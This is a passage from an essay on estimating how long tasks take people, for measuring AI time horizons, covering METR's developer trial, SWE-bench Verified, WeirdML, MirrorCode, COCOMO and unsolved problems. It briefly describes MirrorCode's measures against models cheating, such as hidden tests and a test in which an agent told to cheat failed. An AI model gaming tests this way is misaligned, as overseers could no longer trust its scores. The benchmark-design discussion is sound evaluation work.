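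*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that shows how well people predict how long their own work will take. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

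For the 110 tasks done without AI, the developers' forecasts were almost right on average. They expected the tasks to take 106 minutes each, and the paper's averages imply that they took about 100. Individual forecasts were much less accurate. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.59, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

For the other 136 tasks, done with AI, even the developers' average forecast was too low, at 87 minutes against an actual average of about 135. After adjusting for differences between the two sets of tasks, the researchers found that AI had made the work 19% slower, whereas the developers had expected it to save 24% of their time. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about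 current ones. But the forecasts suggest that an evaluator should ask how long a task would take without AI, since experienced people could predict that but not the effect of a new tool.

After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. An evaluator should therefore correct estimators with recorded times rather than the times they remember.

The trial was also an easy test of forecasting, because the researchers asked for tasks of at most two hours and the developers knew the code extremely well. They also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, 11 of them because the work proved too hard. The forecasts for those 11 tasks were probably among the worst, and the averages exclude them.

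Estimates for longer projects are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own work to go smoothly despite knowing that similar work has usually overrun. Across the research on time predictions, however, people guess too high about as often as too low, and they show no general optimism about small software tasks. For software projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun is about 20%. The average overrun in surveys of software projects is higher, at 30 to 40%, because a few very late projects raise it.

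Part of this overrun occurs because managers are more likely to approve projects whose estimates are too low, so finished projects would show overruns even if estimators were unbiased. This doesn't apply when an evaluator asks about tasks nobody plans to do, so adding a standard 30 or 40% to those estimates could overcorrect. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks with the longest estimates can even create the opposite bias, because those tasks are more likely to have been overestimated.

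Even a 40% overrun is far smaller than many of METR's errors, partly because professionals can often drop a feature to stay within the estimate. An evaluator's error is likely to be closer to METR's, whose researchers had to guess how long a stranger would need for a fixed task with a fixed pass mark.

### What pushes estimates up or down

Any number that people see before making an estimate can pull the estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested this on 410 developers in seven countries. They asked some developers whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated their actual rate. In the part of the sample used to test a remedy, the median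 estimate was 10 lines per hour after the low number and 100 after the high one.

A workshop of two to three hours on biases in judgement reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Among developers who attended, the median after the high number fell to 30, while the median after the low number stayed at 10. These developers were judging a project they had already finished, and anchoring can probably have an even larger effect when nobody has attempted the project.

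Warnings don't seem to help much either. Shepperd and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a customer admitted having no experience of software and guessed that a project would take about two months. The guess still strongly affected developers' estimates. An evaluator therefore shouldn't mention a time limit, a budget or the hope of finding month-long tasks. If the estimators see examples with known times, the examples should range from much shorter to much longer than the tasks being estimated.

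Irrelevant details can also raise estimates. In six experiments with 461 students and practitioners, *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (Gren and Berntsson Svensson, 2021) found that people estimated more effort when a specification contained obsolete requirements. The effect was smaller in a field setting than among students. An evaluator should delete obsolete requirements instead of telling people to ignore them.

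Experts who have seen the solution probably give lower estimates. A repair may change only three lines of code, and someone who sees those lines can easily overlook the two days it took to find them. But a solution can also reveal work that the task description doesn't mention, so the evaluator may want experts to see it. Experts can give one estimate before reading the solution and another afterwards, and the evaluator can use the tasks with measured times to check which set is more accurate.

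Familiarity with the codebase also lowers estimates, because maintainers know how quickly they could do the job themselves. But the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers is too large to use as a multiplier for a maintainer's estimate of a long project. It came mostly from five-minute jobs, on which contractors spent most of their time learning the codebase. That learning would be a much smaller share of a month's work.

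Knowing how an AI did on a task is especially harmful to an estimate. Estimators who hear that a model finished the task in 20 minutes may think it easy, and if they hear that every model failed, they may think it very hard. Estimated time would then appear to predict AI success even if it had little to do with how long the work takes a person. The simplest protection is to collect the estimates before running any model. METR took a similar precaution with SWAA, its set of very short tasks, by writing all of them before seeing any AI attempts.

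### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI asked human annotators to estimate how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The annotators chose from four brackets: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

Kwa and colleagues needed a single number for each bracket to compute time horizons, so they used the geometric mean of its two ends. For a bracket of one to four hours, that is two hours. They also timed people on six of the problems, for seven attempts in total.

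| Annotators' bracket | Time METR assigned | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 33 minutes (four problems) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not measured |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes (two problems) |
| More than 4 hours | 8 hours | not measured |

The estimates for the longer problems were about right, but the four shortest took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and only one of those times fell within its estimated bracket. The annotators may still have been right about someone who had spent a few hours learning the code, which METR's people had not. If learning it added about half an hour to every problem, a 4-minute repair would take 34 minutes and a 2-hour repair two and a half hours, roughly as measured. Six problems are too few to confirm this, but if so, the error comes from estimating for one kind of worker and timing another,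 and has to be corrected by adding time. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would make the estimates for the long problems far too high.

Underestimating how long only the easy problems take makes weak models look weaker than they are. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over 6 minutes on METR's own tasks, whereas the stronger o1 had similar horizons on both. The underestimates also shorten the measured doubling time, which makes progress look faster.

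The brackets add further error. In the two middle brackets, the assigned number can be off by a factor of two even if the annotator chose the right bracket. The lowest bracket has no natural starting point. METR's figure of 3.9 minutes corresponds to a range of 1 to 15 minutes, and starting the range at 5 minutes would have more than doubled the figure. For the top bracket, METR chose an upper limit of 16 hours. This choice had little effect because only three problems were in that bracket, but most problems in a set of long tasks would fall there. "More than four hours" covers both a day's work and a year's, so evaluators of long tasks should ask annotators for a number instead of a bracket.

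### WeirdML

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its author couldn't afford to pay people to solve them, so he instead asked language models to estimate how long people would take. *WeirdML Time Horizons* describes the method and prints the prompt almost in full.

Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) estimated how long a person would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each of 17 problems, for a total of 340 estimates. In one of the problems, each example is a set of 512 points in a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The solver gets 1,000 labelled examples and has to write a program that recognises the shape in new ones.

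The prompt described the reference worker unusually well, as the median AI researcher, working alone, who knew the standard software but had no experience with this exact problem. They could search the internet and use ordinary autocomplete, but had no AI assistance. They could experiment on their own machine for as long as they liked, but could make only five official submissions, each limited to two minutes of running time.

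The estimating models also saw programs that other AI models had written for the same problem, one from each ten-point score band that had any, along with each program's score and output. The estimating models first had to describe the main challenges, then give their reasoning, a number and a unit for each score. The prompt contained no examples of problems with known human times.

Two features of the request make the estimates harder to interpret. Random guessing among five shapes scores 20%, so reaching 25% on that problem takes very little skill, but the same score may take much more on another problem. The prompt also included an instruction to give "a very large amount of time" if a score seemed impossible. The analysis treats these answers as numbers of hours, even though they indicate doubt that anyone could reach the score.

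The author ran each tested model about five times per problem, marked every run as a pass or fail at each of the five scores, and fitted a curve like METR's. The resulting horizons are several times longer than METR's for the same models:

| Model | Horizon on WeirdML (95% interval) | Horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.9 hours (1.0 to 3.5) | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours (8.6 to 24.1) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
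| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours (21.6 to 62.4) | about 12 hours |

These intervals come from resampling the 17 problems, so, like METR's, they leave out any error that the time estimates share.

The author also used each of the four models' estimates as a separate data point instead of averaging them. This spreads the points along the time axis and probably flattens the curve. The author expects little effect on the 50% horizon, but an 80% horizon taken from a flattened curve would be too short.

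The four models sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten, and there were signs of a large shared error. The author's own estimates for three of the problems, made before looking at the models' answers, were lower by a factor of 3 for a score of 25% and a factor of 8 for a score of 95%. The author was fairly sure that the models' estimates were too high for the hardest scores, because someone with weeks to spare can find shortcuts, such as labelling data by hand or working out how the data was generated.

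Correcting all the estimates to match the author's own made the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter, which brought them close to METR's. The author thought this was probably a coincidence. The two sets of horizons are hard to compare because METR's tasks are different and its contractors are probably faster than a median researcher without AI. The doubling time changed much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7.

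Another check counted against the correction. If human time measures difficulty for AI consistently, a model should have about the same horizon on high scores as on low ones. GPT-5's horizon was shorter on the high scores, and the correction widened the gap. The author suggests that two tasks can take a person equally long for different reasons. One may need a clever idea and very little code, while the other needs a lot of routine code, which is much easier for an AI.

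But the test may be biased towards the uncorrected estimates. The estimating models were given AI-written programs for each score level where any existed, so their input also showed which levels had none. If the models gave longer times for scores that AI rarely reached, their estimates would fit AI performance better than the author's, even if the author's were more accurate for people. Someone could check this by collecting the estimates again without the AI programs and seeing whether they change.

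### What to check a language model's estimates against

The author's three estimates are a useful warning, but they are still one person's guesses. Agreement among several language models would also be weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text and could share the same misconceptions. A smooth trend in the resulting horizons is also weak evidence, because the trend would be just as smooth if every estimate were too high by the same factor.

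In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for each task, then compared the answers with outside data. They gave the models full task descriptions and examples showing the expected range of difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates covered too narrow a range and barely distinguished between the longer time brackets. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor wouldn't fix this, though the fitted line described earlier might. The outside data here were also only annotators' estimates, which METR found to be far from contractors' times on the shortest problems.

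Cybench, a set of computer-security contest problems, records each problem's first-solve time, which is how long it took until the first team in the contest solved it. The two models put the problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated these times. The quickest of many teams will be much faster than a typical expert, so the models' estimates may be closer to an ordinary professional's time than the comparison suggests. Liu and colleagues left out problems that no AI model had solved, so the check doesn't cover the hardest ones.

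The most informative check would compare the estimates with measured times for the same kind of reference worker on tasks similar to the evaluator's. The times should be unpublished, because a language model may have seen published ones in training and could repeat them without being able to estimate anything new. For WeirdML, even a few paid attempts at the lower scores would show whether the models' estimates or the author's were closer. They wouldn't establish the times for 95%, where the estimates disagree most and some run to weeks or months. The evaluator would also have to repeat the check after changing the model or the prompt, because a correction factor for one model's estimates may not suit another's.

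## Using the records of finished projects

A finished project can show how long people actually took, rather than how long someone thinks they would take. The evaluator looks for past work that resembles the task, finds out how many hours it took, and adjusts the total for the differences. Hardly anyone keeps records for this purpose, so the adjustments can matter more than the recorded figure. The method also needs a finished project, which rules out problems nobody has solved.

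### Turning a record into person-hours

A good match shares both the task's starting point and its end product. Inventing a program, rewriting it in another language and extending somebody else's version are different jobs, even if each produces 10,000 lines of code. The evaluator should choose the projects before looking up how long they took, since it is tempting to drop the ones whose times are unwelcome.

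Timesheets come closest to what the evaluator needs. A budget also works if it separates staff costs from other costs. For example, $300,000 of staff costs at $100 an hour is 3,000 hours. Published accounts often give only the number of people and the dates.

Open-source software usually has a commit history, a list of every saved change with its author and time. A common way to estimate hours from it is to group commits less than two hours apart into one working session, then add an allowance for the work before each session's first commit. Suppose a developer commits at 10:00, 10:40, 12:10 and 16:00. The first three commits form one session spanning 2 hours 10 minutes, and the last is a session of its own. With an allowance of two hours per session, the day comes to 6 hours 10 minutes. With half an hour, it comes to 3 hours 10 minutes. Because the allowance changes the estimate so much,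 it should be based on data from developers who also kept timesheets. Even then, it won't account for a week of reading or an experiment that the developer threw away without saving.

Companies have better records. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, entries in the issue tracker Jira and calendar appointments. Calendars show the meetings that a commit history leaves out. But the data belong to an analytics company, so most evaluators would have to persuade a firm to share its own.

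The next step is to correct the recorded figures. Suppose a published account says that five people built a similar tool in six months, and one of them recalls that they spent about half their time on it.

| Step | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| 5 people × 6 months × 167 hours | 5,010 |
| Half-time work | 2,505 |
| Remove the 30% spent on features the task doesn't include | 1,754 |
| Remove the 15% spent coordinating the team | 1,490 |
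| Add 80 hours for a newcomer to learn the field | 1,570 |

The half-time figure is the least reliable. If the five people gave the project only a third of their time, the estimate falls to about 1,070 hours. It is worth spending an hour on the phone with one of them before refining anything else.

The last row corrects for learning time. People who build something in their own job usually know a lot about it already, while METR's baseliners start with little context, so a professional's record leaves out learning time that METR's scale includes. The correction adds hours instead of multiplying them because a newcomer has to learn the field only once, however long the project is.

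### Reference-class forecasting

One old project is a weak guide because it may have gone unusually well or badly. In reference-class forecasting, the evaluator collects a group of similar projects and uses the distribution of their outcomes as the estimate. The evaluator doesn't have to imagine the steps of the new task, and so can't forget one.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often illustrated the idea with a mistake of his own. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague, an expert on curricula who had also estimated about two years, how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

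When a task has no existing estimate, the times of comparable projects can supply one. Suppose seven such projects took 300, 420, 500, 700, 900, 1,400 and 2,600 person-hours after correction. Their geometric mean is about 760 hours. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, an eighth comparable project has an 80% chance of taking between about 240 and 2,400 hours. That range is wide, but it is based on how much real projects varied, which is better evidence than an estimator's confidence.

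The difficult part is deciding which projects count as similar. "Command-line tools written by one person" might have hundreds of members, most of them unlike the task, while "tools for evolutionary trees written in Go" might have one. A sensible compromise is to start with a fairly broad class and adjust for one or two features that clearly affect effort, such as size. Jørgensen's teams estimated whole projects well only when they remembered very similar ones, so it is worth searching for close matches even if most searches fail.

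### MirrorCode

Finished software can also supply the task itself. An evaluator hides the code of an existing program and asks an AI to rebuild it. The original program is the standard for a correct answer, and its size gives some indication of the work involved.

*MirrorCode* describes the largest test of this kind that includes a human time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed the test with METR and released it in June 2026. It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The model gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. It has no internet access.

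Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version has to produce exactly the same output as the original. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so a model can't pass by storing a table of the right answers. Epoch AI also scores the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new version can't secretly call it. When the researchers told an agent to cheat, it didn't manage to.

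At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The benchmark's paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

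The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

Strictly, the model failed, because MirrorCode counts a task as solved only at 100% and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They missed an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations, and Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect. The gap between near-perfect and 100% may also explain a disagreement about the largest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* says that no model solved any of them, while the paper, as Clark quotes it, lists Apple's 61,000-line configuration language pkl as a success. The pass mark also greatly affects an estimate of how long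 a person would take. An engineer might have a useful gotree running after a month and then spend another month on the last few dozen tests.

#### Where the 2 to 17 weeks came from

The range appears to be a judgement rather than a measurement, since Epoch AI introduces it with "we believe" and doesn't mention a timed attempt beside it. Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's developers,спoke about its human times before the release in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. He wasn't talking about gotree's range in particular, but he called the times guesses and said, "We don't have data on this." His example was another target of about 16,000 lines, a program that converts the text format Markdown into web pages. His personal guess, which he called "extremely speculative", was that an experienced engineer would need several weeks.

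The human time for gotree is therefore an expert estimate, like those in the previous section, even though the project is finished. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 17 weeks is about 5.8 weeks. Applying the factor of four that covered most of METR's own estimates gives a range of about 1.5 to 23 weeks, so Epoch AI's range is probably a little too narrow.

The low end is also hard to believe. To finish 16,000 lines in two 40-hour weeks, someone would have to write 200 lines an hour while also reading the documentation and experimenting with the original. Over seventeen weeks, the rate would be about 24 lines an hour. A rebuilt version could be shorter than 16,000 lines, but probably not by enough to make two weeks plausible.

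The gotree developers' commit history could provide a rough check. It would include the time they spent deciding what the toolkit should do, so it should give a figure above the true rebuilding time. If that figure were below 17 weeks, the top of the range would be too high.

#### Whether the model remembered the code

All this assumes that the AI did the work the human time covers. MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, and the models have probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs that models had memorised their code. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it contributed.

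That seems right for the benchmark as a whole, but it is less informative about any one program, because a model may have learned a toolkit's design without being able to recite its code. An engineer who had once read gotree's source would also rebuild it faster than one who hadn't, and the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is presumably for an engineer who hasn't read it.

A reader of *The Epoch Brief* raised a different objection, that the targets have little architecture and are mostly collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. If so, gotree is partly a bundle of short tasks, and its total hours exaggerate its difficulty. Its more than 40 commands do look like a bundle, but they have to share the code that reads and represents a tree, which somebody has to design first. Giving four of the commands to an engineer who hasn't seen the rest would show how much of the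 work is shared.

### What an old cost model gives for the same program

Software managers have long estimated effort from program size. The best-known formula is Basic COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 completed projects. For small teams doing familiar work, it is

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

Larger programs need more coordination, so the exponent is slightly above 1, and doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.07. For gotree, 16^1.05 is 18.4, and 2.4 times that is about 44 person-months, or about 192 weeks of one person's work. That is 11 times the top of the MirrorCode range and 96 times the bottom.

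The two figures differ by a factor of 96 because they describe different jobs. Ordinary error in the formula is too small to explain the gap. Boehm found that Basic COCOMO came within a factor of two of the real effort for 60% of the projects in his own data, which is poor accuracy but far from an error of a factor of 96.

COCOMO covers everything from designing the product to testing the finished system, including management and documentation. The engineer in MirrorCode starts with the documentation already written and a working program they can run to settle any question about what the software should do, so nobody has to interview users, argue about features or hold a meeting. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, describes two extremes in the blog *The Shape of Code*. At a hackathon, his default estimate for almost any non-trivial requirement is a couple of hours, because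 he finds an existing library and writes a little code around it. In a very bureaucratic organisation, meetings, documentation and testing can take so long that the coding time hardly matters.

Leaving out those activities doesn't close the gap. In Boehm's breakdown, writing and testing individual pieces of code takes about 40% of the effort on a project of this size. For gotree, that would be about 18 person-months, or 76 weeks, which is still more than four times the top of the range. Some of the remaining difference must come from better tools since 1981, and some from programmers writing much faster when every question about the program's behaviour has an answer. The MirrorCode guess may also be too low.

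The seL4 project helps to separate these explanations. seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built it, published a breakdown of their effort in 2009. They first wrote a working prototype in the language Haskell, which took about two person-years including design, documentation and testing. They then rewrote it as 8,700 lines of C in about two person-months.

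COCOMO gives 23 person-months for the 8,700 lines of seL4. Design and coding together took about 26, so the estimate was nearly right for the whole job. It was about 12 times too high for the rewrite alone, which is close to the gap between COCOMO and the top of the range for gotree. At the speed of the seL4 rewrite, 16,000 lines would take about 16 weeks.

This is only one project, and the match is partly luck, since the version of COCOMO for software tied closely to hardware gives 48 person-months. The seL4 team could read the prototype's code, which should have made them faster than someone rebuilding gotree without seeing its code, but kernel code needs more care than most of a tree toolkit. Still, the team was rewriting a program whose behaviour they had already settled, and their record makes the upper part of Epoch AI's range much more plausible than the lower part. An evaluator who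 needs a single figure for gotree would do better to use three or four months than the 5.8 weeks in the middle of the range.

Working out the specification can be much of the work even when a program already exists. In *SWE-Recreation* (Ding and Xiao, 2026), an agent has no manual or stated goal and has to use an application until it understands what the application does, then rebuild it. A hidden checklist of complete workflows determines the score. The human time for such a task should include the exploration, so an evaluator couldn't reuse a time from MirrorCode for a program of the same size.

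Line counts can also mislead badly. Another MirrorCode target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a data table. Clark gives its size as 87,000 lines, presumably because the count covers the larger toolkit it belongs to. With that count, the COCOMO estimate would be 261 person-months, or nearly 22 person-years. Before using any formula based on size, the evaluator has to check that the lines belong to the task.

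### Setting AI projects beside old records

The seL4 team became famous for formally verifying their kernel after writing it. They proved mathematically that its C code does what its specification requires, and a computer checked the proof. People usually put the effort at 20 person-years, which makes it a tempting reference point for any AI that does formal verification.

According to Klein and colleagues, however, about 9 of those 20 years went into general tools and libraries for writing proofs. The proof of seL4 itself took 11, and they expected a similar kernel to need only 6 once the tools existed. The same careful record therefore supports estimates of 20, 11 and 6 years, and the right one for a given task depends on whether the AI starts with the tools.

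The scope of the proof also matters. Suppose an AI proves, for each of 100 open-source libraries, that the library can't crash with a memory error. Multiplying 100 by 20 person-years would give a meaningless estimate of 2,000 person-years, because proving that a program never fails in one particular way is usually far easier than proving that it does everything it should. A fair estimate would have to be based on how long people took to prove similar properties of similar libraries with today's tools.

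AI-built compilers raise the same problem of scope. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

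COCOMO would estimate 302 person-months, or about 25 person-years, for 100,000 lines. But the formula describes code written by people, and Carlini notes that language models often write functions that already exist in the same program. He assigned one agent just to merge the duplicates. Line counts therefore overstate the effort people would need to write the same software, perhaps by a lot.

A small compiler written by one or two programmers would be much closer in scope to Claude's compiler than GCC, the standard free C compiler, which many people have developed since the 1980s. Claude's compiler uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which finish the translation, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are off.

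Carlini also did part of the work himself, mostly on the tests and feedback that kept the agents on course. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in the Linux build, he wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for a different fault. A human team's records would include that kind of work, so an evaluator has to subtract it from the team's total or, better, report the AI's result as the work of a model with an expert's help.

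MirrorCode and the compiler project both involve existing software with clear behaviour to check against. Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers and languages, reviewed Claude's compiler. He thinks that rewriting and translating software is becoming work for AI, while design and judgement become more important (summarised in Willison, 2026). If so, anchors from rewriting projects would exaggerate how much original work an AI can do, even if the hours were perfectly accurate.

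### How the records themselves mislead

People rarely write up projects they abandoned. In the earlier example, seven finished projects had a median of 700 hours. Suppose three similar teams gave up after 1,000 hours each. Half of the ten projects would then have taken more than 1,000 hours to finish. Leaving out the failures makes a task look shorter, just as it does when METR drops failed attempts. The problem is probably worse here because the evaluator may never learn about the failures. Asking a company for every project it started in a given year, rather than only those it finished, would help.

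Finished projects may also have delivered less than their founders planned, because a team that runs out of time cuts features and calls the smaller product finished. The recorded hours are then too low for the original specification, so the evaluator should take the task's scope from the final product.

Better tools have the opposite effect. Boehm's projects date from the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers had no internet to search and far fewer ready-made libraries. The reference worker in an anchor based on them is much slower than a present-day engineer, even one without AI. The seL4 team's expected drop from 11 person-years to 6 shows how much tools can matter within a single project.

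AI assistance makes the records of recent projects harder to use, because they don't show how long the work would have taken without it. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by asking language models how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of unaided work, up from 2% a year earlier. Commit histories can't supply these figures, because they can't record more than 24 hours in a day. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. Using a language model to supply the hours also means the evaluator is relying on estimates again, not recorded times.

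AI also changes how a project's hours are divided between coding and review. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. An estimate that adds review time from older projects to coding time from a recent one will therefore be wrong.

The simplest way to avoid projects whose programmers used AI is to choose ones that ended before about 2022. But if those projects are public, their code is likely to be in the training data of the models under test. The models may not have seen the code of public projects from the last few months, but the programmers probably used AI. Unpublished company projects from before 2022 avoid both problems, but an evaluator would have to get the code as well as the timesheets, and find someone who still remembers what the team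 was asked to build.

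## Problems that nobody has solved

When nobody has solved a problem, an evaluator has no successful attempt to time and no finished project to look up. The evaluator can use only the work people have put in without success and experts' guesses about how much more it would take.

### Years open and hours worked

The number of years a problem has stood open is easy to find, but it includes all the years in which nobody tried to solve it. In September 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an enciphered letter that Napoleon's stepson sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the decoding took one prompt, one image and six hours.

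A coded letter went undeciphered for 217 years, mostly because nobody was working on it. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that it had "lain ignored" in an online archive and that decoding it without digital tools could have taken weeks. Church explained that historians have more important problems to solve. Counted as one person's full-time work, 217 years is over 400,000 hours, while a few weeks is 100 to 200. Using the time the letter went unsolved to measure its difficulty would therefore give an estimate more than 2,000 times too high.

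Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. Tomokiyo expected some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is too little data to work with, not because of their age.

Mathematics has neglected problems too. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom writes that many of the problems AI has solved had been obscure and forgotten, and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. A few others were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

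The hours that competent people have spent on a problem are a better guide to its difficulty, but hardly anyone records them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) contains one exception. For decades nobody could find a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on the problem, or about 4,000 hours if she worked on it full time. An evaluator can ask specialists for similar figures and add them up. The total will probably be too low, because people who gave up without publishing anything are hard to find.

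### What failed hours imply

Every attempt on an unsolved problem is censored, so each gives only a minimum time. To combine many such attempts, the simplest method assumes that every hour of expert work has the same small chance of producing the solution. If the mean solving time is m hours, the probability of no success in T hours is

e^(−T/m)

If the mean solving time is m hours, the chance that T hours of work all fail is about 5% when T is three times m. So if T hours of work have all failed, the mean exceeds about T/3 with 95% confidence. For example, fifteen people working full time for a year put in about 30,000 hours. If they all fail, the mean is probably above 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work.

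METR's task lengths are closer to medians than to means. Under the same assumption, the median is 69% of the mean, so the comparable limit is about 6,900 hours.

This is only a lower limit on the mean, because 30,000 hours without a success would be even less surprising if the mean were a million hours or the problem had no solution. An upper limit requires at least one success. If someone then solves the problem in 2,000 hours, the best estimate of the mean is 32,000 hours, the total time divided by the number of successes. Dropping the failures, as METR does for its baselines, would give 2,000.

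The 95% figure also depends on the evaluator choosing the problem without knowing how the attempts turned out. Suppose mathematicians spend 30,000 hours on each of 100 problems with a true mean of 8,000 hours. They will solve about 98, and the other two will stay on the list of open problems. An evaluator who picks tasks from such a list sees only the failures, so the T/3 rule will wrongly put both problems above 10,000 hours.

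### Why the chance of success isn't constant

A thousand people who each spend 30 hours on a famous conjecture will mostly try the same obvious ideas. Together they put in 30,000 hours, but they may have learned little more than the first few did.

Repeated attempts at a problem can be far from independent draws, as AI results show. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Separately from the main test, Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra several times on many of the conjectures. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more only some of the time, while 172 attempts on 56 others all failed. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If each attempt were an independent draw with a 7% chance of success,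 the chance of six successes in a row would be less than one in a million. The successful attempts also overlapped, since the six disproofs of the conjecture it resolved six times seem to contain only three distinct arguments. People's attempts probably overlap less, because mathematicians differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

Many hours of failed work on a problem may mean that known ideas can't solve it, rather than that it needs more time. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that known ideas are enough, and that if they are, solving the problem would take 10,000 hours on average. After 30,000 hours without a solution, the chance that they are enough drops to about 5%. The human time then depends mostly on when somebody has a new idea, and the hours already spent can't predict that.

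People also differ in what they know. If none of the fifteen people in the example knew the technique that the problem needs, we can infer little from their 30,000 hours about how long a specialist who knows it would take. Later solvers also start with what earlier ones learned. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on a problem that OpenAI's AI solved in August 2026. Those years led to some of the work Yuen is proudest of, so it would be wrong to count them only as failed hours.

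Some failed attempts could not have succeeded, because they aimed to prove something false. Erdős's first problem, from 1931, is to find how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two subsets may have the same sum. GPT-6 Astra disproved the answer Erdős had conjectured. The time people spent trying to prove his conjecture can't be used to estimate how long a person would need to find the disproof.

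The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, also turned out to be false. It says that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, can't be solved in much less than exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), two people soon posted simpler proofs. Simplifying a known solution takes much less time than finding one, so an evaluator shouldn't use the time spent simplifying to estimate how hard the original problem was.

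### How FrontierMath: Open Problems describes difficulty

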